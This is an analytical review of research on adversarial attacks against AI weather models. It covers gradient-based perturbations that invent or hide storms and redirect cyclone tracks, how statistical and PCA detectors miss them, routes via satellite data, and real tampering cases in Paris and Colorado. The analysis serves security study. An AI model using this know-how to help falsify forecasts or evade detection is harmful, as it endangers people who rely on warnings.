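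Their paper also contains the main reason to doubt this. In an earlier chapter, they describe adjoint models as a "mainstay" of physics-based forecasting. An adjoint model carries sensitivities backwards through a physics-based forecast, as backpropagation does through a neural network. If a small change δx₀ in the starting state grows into δxₜ = M δx₀ by time t, where M is a very large table of numbers, then

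gradient at the start = Mᵀ × gradient at time t

Mᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The formula is the chain rule from the two-step example, written for all the variables at once.

Weather centres have used adjoints for decades. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a review, explains that adjoints led to ECMWF's 4D-Var because they show how to adjust the starting state to fit the measurements. Forecasters also use adjoints to estimate how much each observation improved a forecast.

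ECMWF routinely computes something close to an attacker's ideal change to the starting state of a physics-based forecast. It creates some of the differences between its ensemble members using singular vectors, which are the changes to the starting state that grow fastest over a set period. It does this to make the ensemble cover the errors that would do the most damage.

An outsider would find it much harder to search for worst-case errors in a physics-based model. Specialists have mostly written adjoint code by hand, which takes a great deal of work. Singular vectors also rely on the assumption that errors grow in proportion to their initial size, which holds only for small changes and short forecasts. Pu and colleagues note that earlier searches for worst-case errors in cyclone forecasts usually looked less than 48 hours ahead, partly because of the computing required. The adjoint of WRF,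 a physics-based regional model widely used by researchers, covers only some simplified versions of processes such as cloud formation.

New software is removing some of these obstacles. In *WRF-JAX v1.1.28*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt WRF in JAX, the framework behind GraphCast, so that a single backward pass covers the equations of motion and all the main physical processes. On one AI chip, they calculated how the final temperature depended on the starting wind, temperature and humidity throughout the region. When they checked the gradients by changing the inputs directly, the median discrepancy was about 3% to 10%, depending on the variable and the size of the change. But they went back only 100 time steps, or 30 minutes of weather. A two-day forecast at the same step length would take 9,600 steps, and they haven't shown that the gradients remain useful for that long.

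An attacker may not need a physics-based model's gradients. Pu and colleagues took the worst-case changes they had calculated with FuXi and put them into WRF. The changes grew faster there than random changes or ordinary forecast errors, and Typhoon Chanthu's track again moved by more than 1,400 km. They argue that FuXi has learned how real disturbances grow, so a pattern that exploits the atmosphere's instabilities works in both models.

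But Pu and colleagues were studying the limits of prediction, not simulating a realistic attack. They changed the starting state directly, without data assimilation, and let each change extend over most of the western North Pacific and much of Asia. They also tested one regional model, not a major weather centre's global system. Even so, the experiment undercuts the claim that physics-based forecasts are out of attackers' reach. Mahendran and colleagues are right that AI models make the calculation easier, but an attacker might do it on a published AI model and use the result against a physics-based one.

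### The same calculation in research

Most people who calculate these gradients are trying to improve forecasts. Froelich and Engelke (2026) write in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* that the gradients that allow malicious attacks also let scientists generate and study extreme events. They steered cyclones in GraphCast's forecasts to see whether the method could produce realistic examples of intense storms. The method controlled the tracks well, but the storms came out too blurred. They also cite a study that used gradients to make a forecast heatwave hotter, to explore how bad such an event could get.

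Researchers also use gradients to diagnose forecast errors. They set J to the forecast's error, and the gradient shows which parts of the starting state the error depends on most. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) does this for chosen regions and variables. In earlier work, Vonich and Hakim also adjusted the starting state to minimize the error, which cut GraphCast's ten-day forecast error by 86% on average over 732 start dates.

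Much of that gain was specific to GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim started another AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted starting states, its error fell by at most 21% on average. The adjustments had corrected errors in the starting states but had also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In their newer study, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, which made the two models' gains much more similar.

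Researchers therefore have to check whether a gradient reflects the atmosphere or a quirk of the model. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) compares AI gradients with those of a physical model's adjoint. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly compares SFNO with COAMPS, a physics-based model, for winds over the Bay of Biscay. Two scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory co-wrote a study of this kind on the 2010 storm Xynthia, which CW3E announced in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025).

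An attacker whose victim runs the published model doesn't have to check whether the model's gradients match the real atmosphere, because the victim's copy responds to inputs in the same way. The attacker can use a gradient to find input changes that make the forecast wrong, even if that gradient would mislead a meteorologist about the real atmosphere.

The two uses also overlap when forecasters decide where to take extra measurements, for example by sending an aircraft towards a developing cyclone. They look for the places where a small error in the starting state would harm the forecast most, since a good measurement is most useful there. Those are also the places where a false measurement could do the most damage.

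## Experiments that falsified forecasts

Since April 2025, at least three research groups have used a weather model's gradients to make it produce a false forecast. They ran the experiments on their own computers with past weather data, without involving a working forecasting service. Each study set its own limit on how much the attacker could change, and some of these limits are much looser than they first appear.

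All the studies solve a version of the same problem:

minimise A( f(X + δ) ), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

X is the true input to the model, δ is the perturbation, and f(X + δ) is the forecast from the altered input. A measures how far that forecast is from the one the attacker wants, and the budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that brings the forecast closest to the one they want. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace today's weather data with data from the day before a past hurricane.

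### Inventing extreme weather in GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues first posted their attack on GenCast in April 2025 and presented the final version at a computer security conference that October. They used a version of GenCast with grid points one degree apart, about 111 km at the equator. GenCast starts from two states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and the attack changes both:

minimise A( f(Xₜ + δₜ, Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁) ), subject to mean(δ) = 0 and sd(δ) ≤ ε for each variable

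The first condition stops the attacker from warming the whole planet slightly, for example. The second limits the standard deviation of the changes, which is their typical size across the globe.

Imgrund and colleagues used ERA5 weather data for 2022. They picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and gave each a random date. For each place, they tried to produce a false forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain two days after the altered input. GenCast's forecasts vary at random from run to run, so they took the median effect over an ensemble of five runs.

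At the largest budget, the attack added an average of 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) to the forecast wind speed, 24.6 °C to the temperature, or 221 mm to the rainfall over 12 hours. On average, it needed about a third of that budget to make the forecast extreme for wind and temperature, and less than a fifth for rain. It needed somewhat more in places far from the equator. To define "extreme", Imgrund and colleagues took the largest departure from normal in each year at each grid point, found the level that only 1% of years exceed, and averaged this level over the globe. The resulting threshold is roughly a once-in-a-century departure, but it is the same everywhere, regardless of the local climate.

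Imgrund and colleagues also tried two existing attacks on diffusion models, one designed for image generators and the other for robot controllers. Neither could produce extreme wind or rain within the budget, and only one could produce extreme heat. Their new attack did better mainly because of its two-stage approximation of GenCast. Replacing this with the cruder approximation that GenCast's developers use in training reduced the attack's effect on rainfall by about two thirds.

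### What the "0.1%" measures

The abstract's figure of "less than 0.1 % of the measurements" refers to how much noise the attack adds, compared with the background error, which is the error of the short forecast that data assimilation starts from. The experiment didn't count altered measurements, and the perturbation could change every value in both input states, more than 10 million numbers in all. The largest noise budget was 0.25%. Extreme wind and heat needed about 0.08% and extreme rain less than 0.05%, and the abstract's figure seems to be based on these results.

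Imgrund and colleagues chose the budget to represent an attacker who controls one satellite. About 100 weather satellites feed ECMWF's data assimilation, so they assumed that an average one accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. To be cautious, they set the budget lower, at 0.25% of the background error. This is a rough estimate, and they didn't simulate what a forged reading would do to the analysis.

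The noise level itself can be read in two ways. Taken literally, the methods section limits the perturbation's standard deviation to 0.25% of the background error's. If the background is typically off by 1 °C, the changes would typically be 0.0025 °C. But the paper's charts label the same percentages "increase in noise", and independent errors add up as squares:

total noise = √(σ_b² + ε²)

For the total to grow by 0.25%, ε must be about 7% of σ_b, or 0.07 °C in the same example. The change is small under either reading, but it is 28 times as large under this one.

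The limit also applies to the globe as a whole, so an attacker can make larger changes in one region by making smaller ones elsewhere. If the entire perturbation fell on 1% of the grid points, the changes there could be ten times as large as the global figure.

### Hiding real disasters

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to remove extreme weather from forecasts that had correctly predicted it. For three past events, they altered the input from two and a half days before the peak, keeping the changes within the same maximum.

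Cyclone Amphan brought floods to India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. In the falsified forecast, the storm dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before it reached land, so the target region stayed dry. The intermediate forecast steps looked like a storm dying out naturally, which would make the forecast more convincing to a meteorologist.

The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave was cruder. It removed the heat from the target region and from untargeted neighbouring areas, but the falsified forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question during a heat wave. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid this problem by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

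For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, researchers lowered the forecast wind at the real landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The predicted track moved to the new site. They had optimised only the wind, but the centre of low pressure moved with it.

These three cases show that the attack can hide a real event, but Imgrund and colleagues don't report how often it succeeds across a larger set of storms and heat waves.

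### Could statistics reveal the attack?

An analysis always contains some error, and a perturbation adds a little more. Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect the extra error with a chi-square test for variance. The test adds up the squared errors and raises an alarm if the total is too far above what ordinary error would produce.

The test was easier for the defender than it could be in reality, because it assumes that the defender knows exactly how large the ordinary errors are and that their size never changes. Real errors vary with the weather and the available measurements, and nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere to compare with.

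For each attack, Imgrund and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that made the forecast extreme. The test caught 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. It caught the two older attacks far more often, at rates above 95% in five of six cases, because they needed much larger perturbations. The researchers conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

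That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The paper doesn't give the test's false-alarm rate, and a detection rate means little without it. Extra noise can only make this test more likely to raise an alarm. If the test used one threshold throughout, its false-alarm rate on clean inputs must therefore be at most 0.2%, or about one false alarm every eight months for a service that makes two analyses a day. A service might accept more false alarms than that to catch more attacks.

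The test also measures only the total size of the errors, not their pattern. The attack works because millions of tiny changes all push the forecast the same way, so a test that looked for patterns might do better. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could look for physical inconsistencies, since their attack doesn't force wind, pressure and temperature to fit together as they do in a real atmosphere. But natural measurement errors also break these relationships, and extreme weather is unusual by definition.

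The detection rates also help show what the noise percentages mean. With 5 million values, the measured variance would differ by about 0.06% from one clean analysis to the next by chance. If the perturbation is literally 0.08% as large as the noise, it raises the variance by less than one part in a million. No such test could detect that increase, so it should flag wind and rain attacks about equally often. If 0.08% is instead the growth in total noise, the variance rises by 0.16%, which is enough for the test to catch some attacks. The second reading, which implies larger perturbations, therefore fits the results better.

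### FABLE and the search for natural-looking changes

Imgrund and colleagues mostly pushed the forecast as far as they could in one direction. Deng and colleagues set a harder task in FABLE, which they first posted in May 2025 and later revised. They asked for a particular value at a particular place and time, such as heavy rain over Iowa that might lead farmers to delay planting. They judged the result on three criteria:

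- **Closeness** is how little the attack changes the input, averaged over all the values.
- **Faithfulness** has two parts: how close the forecast comes to the requested value at the target, and how little it changes everywhere else.
- **Realism** is whether neighbouring places and successive times stay as strongly correlated as they were in the original data.

FABLE doesn't change the weather values directly. It first separates them into broad patterns and fine detail with a wavelet transform. For two neighbouring temperatures of 10 and 12 °C, the transform stores their sum and their difference, each multiplied by a constant. Doing this in time, latitude and longitude gives eight sets of numbers, called bands, ranging from the broadest pattern to the finest detail. The attack then solves

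minimise ‖Y′ − g(X′)‖ + λ Σ ω_b ‖C_b − C′_b‖, subject to |X′ − X| ≤ ε at every point

Here g is the model, X′ is the altered input and Y′ is the forecast the attacker wants. C_b and C′_b are the original and altered values in band b. The weights ω_b penalize changes to fine detail less than changes to broader patterns, and λ sets how much keeping the alteration inconspicuous matters relative to producing the target forecast.

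Deng and colleagues attacked two models, CLCRN and a modified FourCastNet. CLCRN forecast daily temperature or rainfall at 1,320 points across North America, 12 days ahead. The modified FourCastNet forecast three days ahead on a coarse global grid, with points more than 600 km apart at the equator. Each version forecast a single variable from that variable's own recent values, whereas an operational model uses dozens of variables. The researchers trained both models themselves, so their white-box access didn't come from published weights.

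For global temperature, Deng and colleagues tried to change the forecast by 9 to 10 °C at random places. FABLE changed the input by an average of 0.0087 standard deviations, or about 0.18 °C. ALA, an existing attack developed for renewable energy forecasts, changed the input by more than twice as much but came far closer to the intended forecast, with an error of 0.63 against FABLE's 3.05. ALA also disturbed the forecast less outside the target. Deng and colleagues write that FABLE was consistently better on this measure, but it was better only on the other three datasets.

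FABLE did worst on rainfall. Its error at the target was 69.4, compared with 69.0 for random noise and 63.0 for the best attack, but it disturbed the rest of the forecast far less than noise did. Without the error of an unaltered forecast for comparison, it is hard to tell how far any method moved the rain towards the target.

The fourth dataset, "total incident solar radiation", seems to be ERA5's record of sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. The sun's position determines this almost completely, so we learn little about weather from a model that forecasts it wrongly.

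FABLE's most useful result is the trade-off between stealth and effect. For North American temperature, when Deng and colleagues raised λ, the average change to the input fell from 0.0135 to 0.0004 standard deviations, but the error at the target rose from 0.39 to 2.05, close to the 2.2 from random noise. An attacker who wants the input to look nearly untouched may have to give up most control over the forecast.

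Three standard methods for spotting unusual data were also tested on inputs altered by FABLE. The simplest, based on principal component analysis (PCA), learns the main patterns in clean inputs and flags inputs that don't fit them. It caught only 7% of the altered inputs. An isolation forest caught 95%, but about a third of its alarms were false, even though a large share of the test inputs had been attacked. Attacks would be rare in a real service, so nearly all the alarms would be false.

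### Large changes to FourCastNet

*Forecasting Fails*, posted in December 2025, introduced an attack called WAAPO and tested it on FourCastNet with a quarter-degree grid and 20 variables. Its goal was to make the forecast for one day ahead look like the weather five days ahead:

minimise ‖f_T(Z₀ + δ) − t‖² + penalties, with δ = 0 outside the chosen variables and region

Z₀ is the starting state, f_T is the forecast at time T (24 hours) and t is the state of the atmosphere at 120 hours. The penalties discourage extreme values and sharp edges. Without the penalty on sharp edges, the altered region showed up as an obvious patch on the map.

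The first version could change all 20 variables everywhere, and it brought the forecast temperature closer to the false target than to the truth. Changing only the temperature near the ground gave a similar result. The most restricted version changed that temperature only within a rectangle covering most of South America. This altered the forecast there, but the forecast still didn't resemble the target. The paper suggests that FourCastNet mixes in information from the unaltered surroundings, which weakens the effect of a local change.

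The results are mainly maps from what appears to be a single starting date, and no success rate is given. The target was ordinary weather shown on the wrong day. The paper's appendix describes how someone might move a hurricane or invent a storm in a forecast, but the experiments included neither.

The paper calls its perturbations imperceptible because they were smaller in total than random noise, but they were concentrated in far fewer values. If the perturbations are in FourCastNet's standardised units, as the comparison with noise requires, the typical temperature change was about 0.76 standard deviations in the global attack and 0.59 over South America. One standard deviation of temperature near the ground is about 21 °C in the ERA5 data that Deng and colleagues used, so the typical changes would be around 16 °C and 12 °C.

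Errors of that size across a continent would be hard to miss. *Forecasting Fails* shows that an attacker can use FourCastNet's gradients to steer its temperature forecast, but it is weak evidence that anyone could do so unnoticed.

### Redirecting cyclones in GraphCast

Forecasters and emergency planners care more about a cyclone's track than about the millions of numbers in a forecast, so several of the researchers behind FABLE attacked the track directly in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (October 2025, revised 2026). They used a one-degree version of GraphCast with TempestExtremes, a program that finds cyclones in a forecast by looking for features such as low pressure and a warm core.

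Cyc-Attack first edits the finished forecast until TempestExtremes should detect a cyclone on the false track. It then searches for changes to GraphCast's two input states that would lead the model to produce a forecast like the edited one, and refines those changes. The second stage is harder because the attacker can change only the two input states, and GraphCast then runs for 38 six-hour steps, or nine and a half days.

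The researchers tested ten major cyclones, including Haiyan, Irene and Zeta. They counted a false track as a success if at least half of its points lay within two degrees (about 220 km) of a track in the falsified forecast. Editing the finished forecast succeeded for 75% of the false tracks. Changing GraphCast's input succeeded for 65%, compared with 4% when the researchers used ALA to change it. Each search with Cyc-Attack took about nine minutes on one high-end processor.

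The attacker had less control the further they tried to move a storm in the forecast. With Hurricane Zeta, from 2020, Cyc-Attack could hide the storm more easily than move it a long way. When the false track averaged 755 km from the original, the storm disappeared from its original track but didn't appear on the false one. At 480 km, it followed the beginning of the false track and then strayed. The attack met the success criterion only at 240 km and 180 km.

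The attack could change each input value by up to three standard deviations, which is a generous limit. The paper compares the altered values with the range in data for 285 real cyclones. Wind and pressure stayed within that range, while geopotential went over it, "slightly" according to the paper. Converted to height, however, the highest altered value for the 500 hPa pressure surface was about 6,460 m, compared with a maximum of 6,030 m in the real data. An excess of 430 m is very large for this quantity, and a simple check for impossible values should catch it. The researchers suggest that a smaller limit would fix this, but they don't report how well the attack would then work.

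The researchers tested a PCA detector like the one in the FABLE study. It flagged three of the ten attacked inputs at a threshold that 5% of clean inputs would exceed, one at the 2% threshold and none at the 1% threshold. It may have missed such extreme local values because it averages its errors over the whole map. When the researchers adjusted it using examples of their own attack, it caught eight of ten at the 5% threshold and seven at the 2% threshold, with no false alarms on the ten clean inputs. It still caught none at the 1% threshold. Ten cyclones are too few to give precise rates, but the improvement suggests that the attack leaves a recognisable pattern.

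### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Model | What the attacker could change | Forecast length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast, one-degree grid | All variables, within 0.25% of added noise | 2 to 2.5 days | Invented extreme weather at 100 places; hid or moved three real events |
| Deng and colleagues | CLCRN and a coarse FourCastNet, both trained for the study | One variable, by up to 2.5 standard deviations at any point | 12 days and 3 days | Small, local changes, but often further from the target than other attacks |
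| *Forecasting Fails* | FourCastNet, quarter-degree grid | Temperature near the ground, worldwide or over South America | 1 day | Global temperature moved towards a false target; the regional attack missed its target |
| *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* | GraphCast, one-degree grid | Wind, pressure, temperature and geopotential, by up to 3 standard deviations | 9.5 days | 65% of false cyclone tracks succeeded |

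The GenCast study is the strongest evidence of the four because it covers many places and dates, uses a leading model with all its variables, and sets by far the tightest limit on what the attacker may change.

All four studies gave the attacker white-box access to the forecasting model. The only component hidden from the attacker was the tracking program in the cyclone study. That study also gives a hint of how much harder an attack is without gradients. The researchers tried a method that only queries the tracker's substitute and estimates the gradient from its outputs. After about an hour and a half, the method showed no clear sign of converging, and it produced none of the ten false tracks. This tested only the tracking stage, so it can't show how well a black-box attack on a weather model would work.

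All four experiments also altered the finished grid that goes into the model, not the raw measurements, so data assimilation could not weaken or reject the changes. The main data were reanalyses of past weather, and the attacker had access to the exact input the model would receive. A real attacker would have to act before that input existed. Imgrund and colleagues propose predicting the input from earlier states, but their reported results don't measure how much a wrong prediction would weaken the attack.

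No published experiment appears to have attacked a weather service's current operational model, although ECMWF's AIFS is public and could be used for one. Results from other models may not apply to operational ones. Even in the random-noise tests by Lehmann and colleagues, AIFS behaved somewhat differently from GraphCast, whose error grew exponentially at first.

The experiments also don't show whether the attacks exploited quirks of the AI models or real instabilities in the atmosphere. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which uses GenCast to look for changes to the atmosphere that would alter rainfall, draws a similar distinction. If an attack exploits only a quirk, a physics-based model started from the same falsified analysis should still be roughly right, and forecasters would see that it disagrees with the AI model. If the attack exploits a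 real instability, both models could be wrong, as FuXi and WRF were in the typhoon experiment by Pu and colleagues. None of the four studies ran its altered input through a physics-based model.

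## What an attacker needs besides the weights

In the published attacks, researchers altered the finished grid of weather data and went no further than producing a false forecast. A real attacker would have to alter the measurements used to make that grid, and would do harm only if somebody acted on the false forecast. Mahendran and colleagues know of no such attack outside research, and expect that one would usually require a security breach, expertise and sustained effort. Imgrund and colleagues think the attack is probably beyond ordinary cybercriminals but within reach of states, and they list several remaining obstacles.

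### From the measurements to the grid

Before using a measurement, weather services check whether it fits nearby readings and those just before it, and whether it is reasonably close to the best estimate of the true value. These checks are good at catching broken instruments, but a forged reading that stays within the instrument's usual error would pass.

In July 2026, MIT Technology Review published *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, an opinion article by four scientists, one of whom works on AIFS at ECMWF. They argue that existing checks can usually catch tampering at one station, but that it would be hard to detect someone changing the readings at many stations at once, each by a plausible amount. Careful checks take hours or days, but forecasts have to go out on time.

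Data assimilation is a bigger obstacle, because a real attacker controls only some of the measurements and can't choose a change for every point on the grid. To a good approximation,

change in analysis = K × change in measurements

K was a single number in the one-thermometer example, but here it is a huge table. Each column shows how one reading shifts the temperature, wind and humidity at all the points around it. An attacker can only combine the columns for the readings they control, so there are many changes to the grid they cannot make.

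Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they skipped this step. They argue that the attack is still realistic because it only adds noise, and less of it than a single satellite could add.

### Would one satellite be enough?

This reply has some merit. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that ECMWF assimilates, and a satellite in polar orbit scans the whole Earth about every 12 hours, so one satellite could influence every part of the grid.

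Imgrund and colleagues say that a single satellite's influence can't be determined precisely, so they assumed an average share of 1%. Their count of about 100 satellites comes from the documentation of ERA5, which covers many decades, so it may include satellites that no longer work. In that case, each working satellite has a larger share.

A small share also makes the attacker's job harder, because a satellite with 1% of the weight has to be wrong by 100 times the change it produces in the analysis. Treat the satellite as a thermometer that is usually off by 2 °C, at a place where the background is usually off by 1 °C. Under the two possible readings of the 0.08% noise figure for extreme wind, the attacker's task looks very different:

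- If the change to the analysis is 0.08% of the background error, it is 0.0008 °C. The satellite's readings have to be off by an extra 0.08 °C, which nobody would notice.
- If the total noise grows by 0.08%, which fits the detection results better, the change to the analysis is about 0.04 °C. The readings then have to be off by about 4 °C, which would more than double the satellite's usual error. A weather centre could well notice that.

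A satellite with 5% of the weight would need an extra error of only 0.8 °C in the second case. So the reply depends heavily on the satellite's share of the weight. Imgrund and colleagues didn't have that number, but weather centres can estimate how much each instrument affects their forecasts.

The reply also covers only the size of the change, but the attack depends on its pattern. Suppose the patterns one satellite can produce make up 1% of all possible patterns and are unrelated to the gradient. The best of them would have about √0.01, or a tenth, of the effect of the best unrestricted pattern of the same size. Extreme wind required at least a third of the largest change allowed, so even the largest change would be too weak with a tenth of the effect.

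The real loss could be much smaller than that. Assimilation spreads each reading over a wide area, and the changes that most damaged Pu and colleagues' typhoon forecasts were also broad. The patterns a satellite can produce may therefore suit an attacker fairly well. To test this, researchers would have to forge one satellite's readings in a copy of a real assimilation system and run the forecast from the result. None of the four attack studies did this, so the claim that one satellite is enough is plausible but untested.

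### Keeping the forecast false

ECMWF runs AIFS four times a day, so a false storm predicted for two days from now has to persist through about eight forecasts before it is due. If the attacker falsifies the data only once, accurate measurements begin to pull the analysis back towards the truth, and the storm may vanish from the next forecast. Each later forecast also gives a small change less time to grow, so inventing a hurricane that is due in 12 hours is much harder than inventing one that is due in two days.

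Imgrund and colleagues point out that the persistence of a falsification could also help the attacker. The background comes from the previous forecast, so it carries part of an earlier falsification into the next analysis. An attacker might therefore be able to spread the attack over several days in smaller steps, though the researchers didn't test this.

How long the attack has to last depends on its purpose. To hide a hurricane from a city, the attacker has to keep the forecast false until it is too late to evacuate. A trader may need only one false forecast if prices move before the next one comes out.

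### Other forecasts and human forecasters

An ensemble makes the attack harder, but perhaps not by much. The GenCast attack worked on the median of five runs, despite the model's built-in randomness. NOAA's AI ensemble is a tougher target because its members also differ in their weights. But the sets of weights all come from the same training process and probably share many weaknesses, and they seem to be public. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that there may be no perturbation that fools every member at once and is small enough to hide in natural noise. An attack that fooled only some members would still make the forecast look less certain, which could warn forecasters or make them hesitate over a real storm.

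Imgrund and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that physics-based models are a better check on AI forecasts. A service that ran a physics-based model only to confirm predictions of extreme weather would not check a forecast from which an attacker had removed a storm. And if the two models disagreed, the AI model might be right, since AI models have predicted some extreme events earlier than physics-based ones.

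The first objection doesn't apply to ECMWF or NOAA, which run both kinds of model every day whatever the AI forecast shows. The second is stronger, but forecasters will still believe a false forecast only if the other models agree with it or they discount those models. Forecasters can also check other centres' models, which start from their own analyses, but many centres use the same satellites, so forged data from one satellite could reach several centres.

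The forecast then has to look right to a meteorologist. The cyclone study, *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, lists zigzag tracks among the signs that would give an attack away. Forecasters also compare each forecast with the previous one and with current satellite images. An attacker couldn't convince them that a hurricane already visible in the Gulf of Mexico doesn't exist, but they would more easily believe a false forecast of where it will go.

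A successful attack might pass for an ordinary forecasting mistake. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) describes five tornadoes that touched down near Kansas City one evening in April 2026, after that afternoon's forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. Several weather balloon launches in the region had been late or missing that morning, which could have contributed, but the National Weather Service says there is no evidence that its models are getting worse. Experts couldn't say for certain why the forecast had failed, even though no attacker was involved.

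Some users act on a model's output without a forecaster checking it. An energy company's trading software, for example, may read the output directly, so an attacker who wants to influence it doesn't have to deceive a forecaster, who would be harder to deceive than other users.

### Who could do it

A state that operates weather satellites is best placed, because it can falsify its own data without breaking into any system. Imgrund and colleagues list the United States, China, India, Japan, Taiwan and several European operators. Such a state would usually have meteorologists who understand data assimilation, and it could keep the true measurements for its own forecasts. Mahendran and colleagues call deliberate manipulation of a state's own satellites "not unthinkable" at a time of hybrid warfare.

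A state could have a military motive for the forgery, since armed forces plan around the weather. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) warns more generally that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data attractive as a military strategy, which would also affect civilians who use the same data. The state would be taking a risk, because other countries that discovered the forgery could stop using its satellites and might stop sharing their own data with it.

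Someone who already works with an instrument or its data doesn't need to breach anything either, and gamblers have tried to recruit such insiders before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, by the historian Jamie Pietruska, recounts how gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities in the 1920s offered government weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperature record. Others altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers. An insider at one weather station couldn't carry out the attacks in the experiments, which would require someone at an organization that handles data from many instruments, such as a satellite operator or a forecasting centre.

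Traders have the clearest financial motive, because expected weather affects the prices of crops, gas and electricity. The scientists in MIT Technology Review imagine traders who bias forecasts of wind and solar output to move the wholesale price of electricity, causing their counterparties to lose money. These traders would need a false forecast, but most bets and insurance policies on the weather pay out based on what an instrument recorded, so a cheat only has to change the record.

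### Tampering for money

According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado), two farmers and others covered or damaged rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 so that the gauges would record too little rain. Some of the gauges belonged to NOAA. The false records triggered federal crop insurance payments. Both farmers pleaded guilty, received short prison sentences and agreed to pay more than $6.5 million in total.

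The suspected tampering in Paris in April 2026 was quicker. The temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on that of 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature on 15 April had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, then rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged.

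Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, used this station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The bets for the two days came to about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount. One trader staked $119 on the second day and made a $21,398 profit, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). No other station in the area recorded that day's spike.

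Traders and independent meteorologists questioned the readings on a French weather forum. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather company that certifies insurance payouts at the airport, reported them to Météo-France, the national forecasting office. Météo-France examined the station and told DL News that it had filed a complaint with the police, based on sensor data and "physical findings" on one of its instruments. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the investigation was still open at the end of August.

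Whoever was responsible didn't need an AI model. They only had to push one reading past a threshold for a few minutes, whereas an attack on a forecast needs a great many small changes that work together. The case is good evidence that people will tamper with weather data for fairly modest sums, but little evidence of whether anyone could falsify a forecast.

It also doesn't show that weather services would catch a subtler attempt. A jump of 5 °C in 12 minutes is easy to notice, and people with money at stake were watching that thermometer closely. Any smaller changes that went undetected would not have been in the news.

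The betting sites have since changed some of their data sources. Polymarket switched to the thermometer at Paris-Le Bourget airport on 19 April. On 14 August, its rival Kalshi began using data from The Weather Company instead of the National Weather Service to settle some bets, including those on New York's daily high, according to Gizmodo's *Kalshi Teams Up With The Weather Co*. Bettors now have an incentive to tamper with the new sources instead.

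### The 2014 intrusion at NOAA

An intruder at NOAA got much closer to the data that feed global forecasts. In early September 2014, an attack compromised important internal systems at NOAA's satellite service, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Successful Cyber Attack Highlights Longstanding Deficiencies in NOAA's IT Security Program* (2016). Less than two months earlier, the office had warned of weak security there in *Significant Security Deficiencies in NOAA's Information Systems* (2014).

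The public first saw the effects on 22 October, when the US centre that runs the national weather models announced that it was no longer receiving all of its satellite data and that this would degrade the models' output. NOAA blamed "unscheduled maintenance" at the time, according to Dark Reading. PBS's *Chinese hackers breach U.S. weather system* (2014) reported that security teams had sealed off the data in response to the breach, and that long-range forecasts became less accurate. A NOAA spokesman said the agency had kept delivering forecasts to the public, according to Security Magazine's *U.S. Weather System Hacked* (2014), but that does not rule out a loss of accuracy.

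*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* cites this intrusion to show that attackers can disrupt the data behind weather forecasts. The intrusion does show this, but the press accounts describe missing data, not false data, and the data went missing because the defenders cut off access to it. A security consultant quoted in The Week's *Chinese hackers attack National Weather Service* thought manipulation was probably not the main aim. Nextgov's *Another U.S. Satellite Hack Traced to China* (2014) quotes another explanation, that the intruders hoped to use NOAA's trusted connections to reach bigger agencies. The attribution to China came from a congressman's second-hand account.

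The episode also suggests that an attacker who only wants to make forecasts worse may find it easier to interrupt the data than to forge them. Mahendran and colleagues note that even a short interruption is a serious problem for ECMWF, which has to publish forecasts every day without delay. Forgery is worth the extra trouble when the attacker wants to produce a particular false forecast or to go unnoticed.

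### Models that forecast directly from observations

Much of the difficulty so far comes from data assimilation. ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP does without this step, and its input can include raw radiation readings from satellites. Other researchers are working on the same idea. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) cites OMG-HD, a high-resolution model of this type.

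A model that takes observations as input would help an attacker in two ways. First, it skips a step that the scientists in MIT Technology Review describe as a quality filter. Second, if the weights are public, the attacker can compute gradients for the individual readings, instead of finding a change to the grid and then checking whether any set of measurements could produce it. Imgrund and colleagues expect that this would let attackers carry out the same attack directly on the observations.

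Mahendran and colleagues describe the same property as an advantage because it makes it easier to measure how much each observation improves an AI-DOP forecast, which helps weather agencies decide which instruments to pay for. An attacker can use the same calculation to find the readings most worth forging.

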